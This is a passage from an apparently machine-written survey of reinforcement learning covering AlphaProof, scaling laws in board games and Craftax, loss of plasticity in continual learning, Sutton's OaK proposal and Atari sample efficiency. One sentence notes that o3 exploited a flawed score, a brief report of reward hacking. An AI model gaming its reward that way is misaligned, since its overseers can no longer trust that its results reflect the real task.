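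Search can also reduce the amount of new experience an agent needs. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, repeats the search on old recorded games with its latest network, which gives better training targets from the same data. With only 200 million frames per game, its median score was 7.3 times the human score, compared with 4.3 times for the best earlier agent without a model.

### AlphaProof

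AlphaProof applies the search-and-learn loop to mathematics. Its environment is Lean, the language in which Bowling and colleagues checked their theorem. A position is an unfinished proof, and a move is a tactic, a proof step such as "use induction". Lean checks each tactic and returns whatever remains to prove. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, each step brings a reward of −1, so a value of −8 is the network's estimate that the proof needs eight more steps.

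Unlike a game, a proof by induction splits the problem into two parts, and the program must prove both. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on an account by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the search passes back the value of the hardest part. If the parts have values of −3 and −8, the search uses −8. An average would make a proof look promising even if one part was hopeless.

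Go programs can generate experience from an empty board, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove. To supply them for its prover, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2025. The system produced many versions of each problem, giving 80 million formal statements according to a summary of the paper in Nature Asia (2025). A mistranslation can still be useful, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove whatever statement it gets.

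For hard problems, AlphaProof also learns during the test. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trains on them until it can solve the original. Unlike a longer search, this changes the network's parameters.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. After several weeks of training, the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

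AlphaProof also relied on people and other models. Experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. All three problems that AlphaProof solved asked for an unknown answer, such as every pair of numbers with some property, but a prover needs a definite statement to prove. According to the *Nature* paper, as quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an ordinary language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed hundreds of candidate answers for such problems. AlphaProof itself began as a pretrained language model.

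Some later provers still use tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level in 2025, as an example. But *Eureka* (2026) describes a study that compared a newer agent with a simple loop in which a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them. The loop solved the same nine open problems as the agent, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. This may mean that when an exact checker is available, elaborate search mainly saves computation.

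### What these successes depended on

All these systems could easily return to an earlier position, predict the result of a move exactly or learn to do so, and get a clear result at the end. Each of these conditions does not hold in many real tasks.

Quick, easy resets matter because search and self-play need a great many attempts. If its games averaged about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero ran more than a trillion simulations in its first three days of training. Physical trials are far slower. When Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google trained robot arms to grasp objects in 2016, up to 14 arms took two months to make about 800,000 attempts. Engineers can train robots in a simulator instead, but Zidan and colleagues list the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems.

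If the model is inexact, extra search stops helping, as in Atari, or finds plans that look good only because of the model's mistakes. Chance causes a different problem, because the original MuZero predicts a single next state for each action. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red or green light at random, and pulling the lever of the same colour then gives a reward of 1. An agent that looks at the light can always get the reward. A model that predicts a single state can't represent both lights, so if it learned from random pulls, it predicts a reward of 0.5 for each lever. The agent would then prefer a certain reward of 0.7 to pressing the button. Stochastic MuZero, published in 2022, added chance events to the model and played backgammon well.

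Planning is harder still when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, and a search that settles on one best move produces a player that anyone can beat after a few rounds. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, but they used search methods designed for hidden cards. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information.

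Even in Go, the score under human rules is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled who controls which areas, so AlphaGo Zero trained under a scoring rule that works for any final position. Most tasks have no such substitute, and a search that maximises a flawed score will find its flaws, as o3 did. Mathematics is only partly an exception, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving.

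Search may still fail when all three conditions are met. When a language model solves a mathematics problem in ordinary text, a program can return to any earlier word, the effect of adding a word is known exactly, and a checker can mark the final answer. Yet DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it could not get repeated rounds of MCTS and training to keep improving its language models. Text had far more possible continuations than chess, and a value model that could judge unfinished answers was hard to train. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in PPO's critic. Without a reliable value estimate, a search has no sound basis for choosing which branches to explore further.

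## Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The agents described so far mostly improved with more computation, but their designers usually learned by how much only after the run. A scaling law would let them forecast the gain from a large run by fitting a formula to the results of small ones. This works well for pretraining language models because the error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as computation grows. It is harder for reinforcement learning agents because they maximise return, which often rises unevenly.

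### Why average return rises unevenly

StarPilot is a shooting game that gives an agent 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Even if its skill grew at a constant rate, its average score would rise slowly at first and then quickly.

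The shape of the curve also depends on how large the designer made each reward. If a bonus were worth 100 instead of 10, the same agents playing the same way would produce a different curve. This is why Rybkin et al. and Fu et al. forecast the resources an agent needs rather than its return.

### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues measure performance in units of computation. They train networks of many sizes and record the least computation that any of them needed to reach each average return. That amount is the intrinsic performance of every policy with the same return. Suppose the results were:

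| Average return | Least computation that reached it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| 15 | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |

An agent that scores 15 on average has an intrinsic performance of 5 × 10¹⁵, even if its training took four times as much computation because its network was the wrong size. Raising the average score from 10 to 20 adds little to intrinsic performance because it takes little extra computation.

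On this measure, the learning curves became regular. Intrinsic performance I depended on the number of parameters N and the number of environment steps E roughly as

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where the other symbols are positive constants. Each term on the right is a bottleneck, one for a network that is too small and one for too little experience. Take the simple case where both α's are 1, β is ½, N_c and E_c are ½, and the units make computation equal to N × E:

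| Network size N | Experience E | Computation used | Intrinsic performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 331 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 400 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Training the small network for ten times as long wastes two thirds of the computation, and no amount of training gets it past 400. With more computation, it is best to increase both the network's size and its experience.

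Hilton and colleagues found that the law fitted three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, once they left out the start of training. The best network size grew as a power of computation, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8. For Dota 2 the exponent was 0.76, so with ten times the computation, the best network is 5.8 times as large and trains on 1.7 times as much experience. They consider the exact exponents uncertain, partly because they used snapshots from long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each amount of computation.

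The digit task has an adjustable setting for how far ahead the agent must consider rewards. The number of steps the agent needed to learn grew roughly linearly with that distance, because each action received credit or blame for more rewards it had not caused. If this holds more widely, longer tasks need proportionally more experience. It may not, because each step of the digit task was independent of the last, which is rarely true of other tasks.

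Intrinsic performance can't be used to forecast a score that no agent has reached. In the first table, a well-sized run with 10¹⁷ FLOPs would have an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁷ by definition, but someone has to do the run to find out what return that corresponds to. The law therefore helps researchers choose a network size, but not decide whether a larger run is worth the money.

On some tasks, a measure of success follows a simple law. In CoinRun, the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, and the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to I^(−0.40) on the easy setting. Ten times the computation would cut failures from 10 per 100 successes to 4. In Dota 2, a skill rating similar to Elo also followed a simple law, except at the highest levels, where Hilton and colleagues suspect their family of models was approaching a maximum.

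### Elo in board games

Ratings had already produced good forecasts in two-player games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the problem's difficulty as well as the amount of computation.

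On Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, each tenfold increase in training computation raised the best achievable Elo by about 500 points, until the agents played perfectly. Jones could confirm that they did by matching the best agents against a program that plays these boards perfectly.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about 7. An agent learned to play almost perfectly on a 9 × 9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, 11 × 11 would take about six days and 13 × 13 most of a year. Formulas fitted to the small boards forecast the results on larger ones well, which is a more demanding test than predicting a longer run on the same task. The forecasts improved as Jones included more board sizes.

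Jones also measured the trade-off between training and search during play. With ten times as much training, an agent needed only about one fifteenth of the search to play at the same strength, so an agent that had examined 64 positions per move could examine about four. The extra training is worthwhile for a program that will play millions of games, because training happens once while search is repeated at every move. More search could replace training only up to a point, because each network's rating levelled off as its search grew.

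Jones noticed that the agents behaved a little like players in a game where each draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins this game two thirds of the time. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the best of n independent attempts beats the best of m with odds of n to m, because every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. Ten times as many attempts therefore adds exactly 400 Elo. This is a useful baseline for judging other slopes, and the Hex agents did slightly better than it.

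Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that playing strength rose more slowly with computation in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They define strength so that a player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of computation is a power law for strength. In both games, strength grew as computation to the power 0.55, so a tenfold increase in computation added 220 Elo.

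Strength also grew as network size to the power of about 0.88 when training was long enough. Together, the two laws imply that the best network size grows as computation to the power of 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62. The networks that did best at each computation budget matched this. Training should therefore stop well before a network stops improving, because the remaining computation would be better used on a larger network.

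As in Hex, ratings flattened near perfect play. Perfect play also exists in chess and Go, but nobody knows how far the best programs are from it.

### When larger networks play worse

In two other board games, the scaling law stopped holding before the agents reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the first set had not reached perfect play.

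To explain this, they counted how often each board position came up. In Connect Four and Pentago, the counts follow Zipf's law, in which the hundredth most common item turns up about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Even random players produce roughly this pattern, because every game passes through the same few openings and then branches out.

One theory of language models uses the same pattern to explain why they improve smoothly with size. It assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A larger network therefore learns additional, rarer skills, each of which helps a little less. AlphaZero agents partly fit this theory. They evaluated common positions most accurately, even though these are mostly openings, which take a conventional search program the longest to evaluate.

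Players remove pieces from the board in Oware and checkers, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings are common in the training data but matter little, because a short search can find the right move. In Oware, larger networks were better at evaluating endings but worse at evaluating openings. The largest network evaluated openings fairly well earlier in training, then got worse at it.

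Neumann and Gros suggest that a network forgets openings more easily than endings because the value of an opening changes as the agent improves, while the value of an ending stays fixed. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing late moves from the training data didn't solve the problem. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller Oware networks would have predicted further gains at the size where performance began to fall.

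### StarPilot and Craftax

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the most complete test of scaling laws outside two-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they used small runs to forecast the performance, best network size and best training settings of much larger ones. The runs used A2C, a simple actor-critic method without a world model.

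They tested it on StarPilot and on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues designed to be hard for existing agents (*Craftax*, 2024). The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and fights down through nine floors to a final boss. The world is different every time, and a successful game takes tens of thousands of steps. The player earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points for each of 65 achievements.

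#### Elo for a game with one player

Neither game has an opponent, so Zheng and colleagues had every agent play the same 1,024 held-out worlds separately, then compared their returns. For each pair of agents in each world, the higher return counted as a win and equal returns counted as a draw. They calculated Elo ratings from these results, with random play set to 0.

Elo depends only on which agent scored more, so an oversized bonus can't distort it. In Craftax, a straight line fitted Elo well across the small runs, while a similar line fitted average return badly and was far off for a larger run.

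Elo ignores the size of a win. An agent that scored 101 in every world would always beat one that scored 100, so its rating would be far higher even though its scores were only 1% higher. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which may not hold for agents that are good at different things. Even an accurate forecast of an agent's Elo rating may therefore not show how much better the agent will be at what its owner cares about.

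#### How the forecasts worked

Zheng and colleagues first searched for good settings by trying seven learning rates and seven batch sizes with four network sizes at seven compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. They fitted formulas to the results for budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOPs and used the formulas to choose settings at 10¹⁷. In Craftax, these settings gave an average return of 63.5, compared with 64.8 for the best combination in the full search.

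Next, they held the computation budget fixed and varied the width of the network. A wider network uses more computation on each frame, so it trains on fewer frames. Elo rose with network size up to a best size for that budget, then fell. In Craftax, the best size grew as computation to the power 0.43. With ten times the computation, the best network therefore uses 2.7 times as much computation per frame and trains on 3.7 times as many frames.

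The heights of these hills between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs gave the law for performance, which for Craftax is

Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀(C) − 1987

where C is the computation used in training. At 10¹⁷ FLOPs this gives 3,806 − 1,987, or about 1,819. Every tenfold increase adds 224 points, so the larger run should beat the smaller one in about 78% of worlds.

They then tested the laws at 10 and 100 times the largest budget used to fit them:

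| Training computation | StarPilot, forecast | StarPilot, actual | Craftax, forecast | Craftax, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Both of the largest runs finished about 80 rating points below their forecasts. An agent with the forecast rating would beat the actual agent in about 61% of worlds, so the forecasts were useful but too optimistic.

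In Craftax, going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs added 98 points, less than half of the 224 that the law predicts, so the last step is less encouraging than the 80-point error suggests. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 10¹⁸ figure is the best over ten network sizes, while the team tried only one size at 10¹⁹. Using the 10¹⁸ score for the network size given by the formula, the gain is 123 points, still only just over half of the prediction. In StarPilot, the same step added 202 points out of an expected 241. The shortfall could come from poorly chosen settings at the largest scale or be the start of a plateau, and a single budget at that scale isn't enough to tell which.

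#### The Craftax record

The largest Craftax run earned 54.0% of the maximum reward. The best published result had been 20.6%, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) still described the game as unsolved. But the new agent trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier one. The record is good evidence that a simple method can achieve a lot with more resources. It doesn't show that A2C is better than the earlier agent's method, because nobody ran that method at the same scale.

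Matthews and colleagues played at roughly five steps per second. At that speed, 135 billion frames would take more than 850 years. One of them, who knew the rules well and could pause to think, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single game.

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) reports good results from a very different method, in which coding agents built on language models write and revise an ordinary program that plays the game. The program reached the last floor in about 50% of 2,048 new worlds. That success rate isn't comparable with 54.0% of the reward, and the coding agents could read the game's source code. Still, the law for A2C describes only how fast one method improves at Craftax, and other methods may improve along quite different curves.

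### What a logarithmic law costs

The Craftax formula is logarithmic, so it has no ceiling, but each additional 224 points requires ten times as much computation. If a run costs $10,000, gaining 224 points would take a $100,000 run, and gaining another 224 would take a $1 million run. Doubling the computation adds only 67 points, enough to win about 60% of the time.

If falling prices let a constant budget buy ten times as much computation every five years, performance rises by about 224 points in that time. Faster progress requires more spending or a better method.

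The slope of the line matters enormously:

| Task | Elo for ten times the computation | Win rate over the smaller run | Computation needed for 1,000 more Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 95% | 100 times |
| StarPilot | 241 | 80% | 14,000 times |
| Craftax | 224 | 78% | 29,000 times |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 220 | 78% | 35,000 times |
| Best of many independent attempts | 400 | 91% | 320 times |

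The slopes depend partly on the game, so they don't measure how well each method learns. In StarPilot and Craftax, a weaker agent sometimes wins a world by luck, which pulls win rates towards 50% and flattens the line. A thousand points also means something different in each game.

### The reversal in Craftax

In the Craftax results, the best network size did not always grow with computation. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. A straight line through the results does not show this reversal.

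Zheng and colleagues attribute the larger network's lack of advantage at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to the order in which agents learned two skills, fighting and descending. On most floors, a player must defeat at least eight enemies before going down. On the first floor the way down is always open, but it is surrounded by rock and reaching it is harder than fighting an enemy, so agents learned to fight first. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs they had learned to enter the dungeon below, which brings more reward, and had largely stopped fighting. Agents could then reuse the capacity that fighting had taken up, so they did not need a larger network, and a smaller one saw more frames for the same computation.

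The records of which achievements the agents completed fit this account, although no experiment tested it directly. The rewards probably contributed too. Matthews and colleagues first made every achievement worth 1 point, and agents learned to avoid the dungeon because they died there quickly. Raising the rewards for harder achievements led agents to enter it. The shape of the scaling curve may therefore depend on reward values that the game's designers chose to encourage exploration.

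#### Interference between rewards

Zheng and colleagues compare the reversal to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Ray Interference* (2019). Ray interference occurs only when getting better at one part of a task makes the network worse at another, and the agent also learns more slowly from things it does badly.

In their smallest example, an agent sees one of two signals and gets a reward for choosing the matching action. One parameter makes the second action more likely whatever the signal, so learning the right response to the second signal spoils the response to the first. If p and q are the chances of responding correctly to the first and second signals, then p changes at the rate

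2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

and q follows the same formula with the letters swapped. Suppose that p is 0.05 and q is 0.5. Then q rises at a rate of 0.11 while p falls at a rate of 0.007. By the time q has reached about 0.97, p is down to about 0.02. The agent has almost nothing left to learn about the second signal, and it so rarely gets the first one right that it has few rewards to learn from. Overall progress is now more than 50 times slower than at the start, and the learning curve looks flat even though the agent could still improve a great deal.

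Supervised learning has no such plateau in this example, because the agent would see the right answer to the first signal even if it rarely chose that answer. With more signals, Schaul and colleagues found more plateaus, each much longer than the one before. Using separate networks for the two signals removed the problem, as did collecting data by acting at random.

This mechanism would make forecasts unreliable in both directions. A run that looks finished may be on a plateau before another jump, and a smooth rise may end when the agent starts on a skill that conflicts with what it already knows. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single scaling law for arbitrary environments, because scaling depends on how each environment's rewards and rules fit together. They left the smallest Craftax budget out of their formulas for training settings because it broke the trend. That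 was reasonable for forecasting larger runs, but nobody can rule out a similar reversal at a larger scale, for example when agents reach a floor that demands a new way of fighting.

### Untested cases

The scaling laws for StarPilot and Craftax cover only one algorithm. Ray interference depends on how an agent collects its data, so an agent that learns from a replay buffer might scale differently.

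The largest gap in research on these scaling laws concerns agents with world models, given how much the argument for this route relies on them. These agents use computation for training the model, practising in imagination and planning, as well as for the policy and the value function. Zheng and colleagues left how to count and divide this computation to later work. Neumann and Gros mention a 2021 result in which the reward of a variant of MuZero grew as a power law in the number of frames. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports a scaling law for the prediction error of a robot's world model, but not for how well a robot performs with it.

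The largest Craftax run was also modest in scale, as OpenAI Five used about 6,700 times as much computation. Forecasts for reinforcement learning on language models extend less far beyond the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds them highly reliable in mathematics only up to about twice the computation used to fit them.

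## Continual learning and the cost of experience

A scaling law describes how good an agent is when its training ends. The agent's designers then usually freeze its parameters, so it plays its ten-thousandth game no better than its first. The long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton describe require an agent that improves for as long as it runs. Current methods make this hard. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) observe that people who want a network to absorb a lot of new data commonly discard it and train a new one on the old and new data together.

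### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton argued in 2024 that an agent should never stop training, based on the big world hypothesis that the world holds too much for any one system to learn. The agent should learn what its present surroundings require and keep revising what it has learned. They expect this to stay true as computers improve. One reason, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to learn.

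Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the corridor, and the exit moves to the other end every 1,000 trips. A frozen policy that always moves right finds the exit on half its trips. An agent that keeps learning and needs 20 trips to adapt to each change finds it on 98%.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalized the idea by treating the world as a computer and the agent as a much smaller program running inside it, so the world is always larger than the agent. They gave the agent the goal of behaving in ever more complex ways that it can still learn to predict, and showed that the agent does worse at this if it stops learning. But this goal rewards continual learning, so the result doesn't show that ordinary goals require it. In their experiments, standard deep networks struggled to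 keep adapting.

### Frozen models that take notes

A large model might adapt well enough with its parameters frozen. In the corridor, a frozen policy with a memory could go to the end where it last found the exit and, if the exit is no longer there, try the other end. It would lose a few steps after each change, whereas the learning agent fails 20 times. Language models already work somewhat like this. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes agents whose surrounding software carries knowledge from one task to the next, such as a constraint the agent has discovered or a procedure for checking its outputs.

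*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that large models trained on different data converge on the same representation of reality. If Huh and colleagues are right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might need no further training in the real one.

The disagreement is about how much of what an agent will meet resembles its training. The corridor rule works because it allows for the exit moving. Notes also suit facts better than skills. For example, a robot can record that a drawer sticks, but it can't make its grip steadier by writing a note.

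In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) compared the two kinds of memory in Memory Maze, where an agent has to find its way back to coloured objects in a maze it has never seen. Their agents normally remember the layout only in context. Letting the best agent also update its world model, policy and critic during each maze raised its score in the largest mazes from 42.0 to 54.1, compared with 67.7 for a person. In the smallest mazes, where context was already enough, the updates made no difference.

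In a simpler version of the test, the same amount of extra training on old data produced almost no improvement, so the gain came from the new experience. But the agent started from the same parameters in every maze, so it carried nothing it learned in one maze over to the next.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent that keeps training can fail in two ways. One is catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new destroys an old ability, as when a robot learns to close drawers and can no longer open doors. The other is loss of plasticity, where the network becomes worse at learning anything new. A robot with this problem might still open doors but learn about drawers far more slowly than a new robot would.

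Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured a network's plasticity by training it on a long series of equally hard tasks. In each task, it learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 photographs. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as or worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five kinds at a time. It kept training on all the earlier kinds, so forgetting couldn't explain any decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but it fell behind after 40 kinds and ended up 5% less accurate.

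The reinforcement learning test used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction never changed, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. More experience therefore doesn't always make an agent better, even at a fixed task. The data an agent learns from change with its behaviour, even when the environment stays the same.

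Inside these networks, the weights had grown and most units had become dormant, meaning that they were hardly ever active.

#### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight in a network should change. It starts from small random weights, and Dohare and colleagues suspected that networks lose plasticity as this initial variety disappears. Their method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some back:

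1. It keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At each update, it selects a tiny fraction of the least useful units for replacement, ignoring any that it replaced recently.
3. It gives each replacement random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network until it has learned something.

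In one layer of 512 units, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of image and gave the best results on the long series of photograph tasks. The walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps, although this also required a slight penalty on large weights. A penalty alone prevented much of the decline, but it kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on good behaviour.

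#### Larger networks

These networks were small by current standards. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle up to 48 times with different samples of text. After each cycle, the researchers measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

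Every model eventually became slower to learn, but larger ones held out for longer. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore lasts 6.7 times as long. Extrapolated, the formula puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Scale helps a lot with a training run of fixed length, but an agent that never stops learning would outlast any such delay.

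The decline was also small, and differences between the languages often obscured it. The models were learning to predict text, so reinforcement learning at this scale may behave differently. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggested continual backpropagation as a remedy but did not test it.

Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that most experiments exaggerate the loss of plasticity by switching tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, networks lost much less plasticity. But abrupt changes can't be the whole explanation, because the robot on a floor with constant friction also lost plasticity, and so did three of the language models when they trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages.

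### What a replay buffer costs

A replay buffer helps reduce forgetting. Successive steps resemble one another, so a network that trains on them in order tends to overfit to recent experience. Training on random samples from the buffer mixes recent steps with old ones.

Replaying stored experience becomes less effective at preventing forgetting as the record grows. If an old task accounts for 100,000 of a million stored steps, it makes up 10% of a random batch. After 9 million more steps of other tasks, it makes up 1%, and a buffer of fixed size would have deleted it by then. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) reports this pattern in agents that learned six tasks in sequence. Agents that kept training without replay forgot each task as soon as they started the next. Keeping a sample of old experience helped, but it helped less as its share of the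 data fell.

Atari agents usually store small grey images of about 7 kilobytes, so a million of them take 7 gigabytes. A robot that records three colour cameras at 224 × 224 pixels, 50 times a second, produces about 80 gigabytes an hour before compression, or nearly 2 terabytes a day. Oak Lab wants to do without a replay buffer, but it will then need another protection against forgetting.

### OaK

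Sutton's OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is a proposal for an agent that learns throughout its life. According to the abstract Amii published, every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions.

Most networks use a single step size, or learning rate α, for all their weights. Suppose a weather predictor has one weight for air pressure, whose effect on rain is stable, and another for a sensor that somebody keeps moving. The first needs a small step size to average over many days, and the second needs a large one to adapt quickly. Sutton's method learns the step sizes by checking each adjustment against the data that arrive next. A weight's steps were too small if it keeps moving in the same direction, and too large if it keeps reversing.

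The agent builds its abstractions in five steps. For a household robot they might look like this:

1. Feature: the robot learns to detect something about its situation, such as whether it is in the kitchen.
2. Subtask: it sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. Option: it learns a policy that solves the subtask, together with a rule for when to stop.
4. Model: it learns to predict the result of the whole option, including where it ends up and how much reward it collects on the way.
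5. Planning: it compares sequences of options, such as going to the kitchen and then filling a glass, instead of thousands of motor commands.

The results of planning show which features were useful, so the robot can keep those and replace the rest. This is Sutton's answer to Javed's complaint that existing models mostly predict the next moment.

#### What works so far

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) demonstrates versions of the first three steps. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns features that change slowly as it plays and often reflect the region of the game it is in. For each feature, it learns one option that raises the feature's value and one that lowers it. Wayfarer concentrates on things it can influence, since an option could otherwise earn credit for a clock's movement.

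After 200 million frames on each of ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1. It did about as well overall as DreamerV3. In shorter runs, its median was 2.5 times that of a version without options, although its mean was only 1.2 times as high. The agent also used options from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge to climb ropes and avoid deadly skulls in rooms it had never entered.

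The complete OaK agent remains a proposal. Wayfarer has no models of its options and doesn't plan with them, and Lintunen and Machado leave both to future work. It still uses a replay buffer, and they list keeping its plasticity among the open problems. Researchers have planned with models of options since the 1990s, but mostly in small problems such as grids of rooms. Learned step sizes have worked mainly in linear predictors and small networks. Continual backpropagation preserves a network's ability to learn but doesn't produce an agent that builds on what it knows.

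### Exploration under sparse reward

Options can also reduce the experience an agent needs. The record Craftax run used 135 billion frames, which only a fast simulator could supply, and much of an agent's early experience earns no reward.

Suppose an agent must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row to get a reward. Random play succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰). If the designer adds a reward after the fifth correct action, the agent needs about 1,024 attempts to find the first half and, once it has learned that, another 1,024 to find the second. That is about 500 times fewer attempts, but the designer has to know what the halfway point is.

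Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions, and that finding a gun in Private Eye, a detective game, takes about 600. Many different sequences would work, so the table treats several choices as acceptable at each decision:

| Decisions in a row | Chance that each is acceptable | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 10²¹ |
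| 70 | 90% | 1,600 |
| 600 | 90% | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 choices of option | 10% | 100,000 |

At one attempt per second, the case in the first row would take longer than the age of the universe. A little skill greatly improves the odds over 70 decisions, but not over 600. Wayfarer reached the gun within the first 6% of its training because a single option took it through the streets. It still didn't score above zero in Pitfall!, where most mistakes lose points or lives.

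### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k, the two-hour limit mentioned earlier, is the standard test of how much an agent can learn from little experience. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the benchmark's 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory, although Private Eye is among them. Kim's world models, which learned from an expert's recordings, belong to a different test.

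Scores use the same scale as Wayfarer's. Researchers report the mean, the median or the average of the middle half of the results, which makes comparisons difficult:

| Agent | World model | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | yes | 0.44 | 0.14 | – |
| Rainbow, improved version | no | 0.54 | – | – |
| SPR (2021) | no | 0.65 | – | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | yes | 1.94 | 1.09 | – |
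| DreamerV3 (2023) | yes | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BBF (2023) | no | – | – | 0.84 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | yes | 2.43 | 1.29 | – |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | no | – | – | 0.96 |

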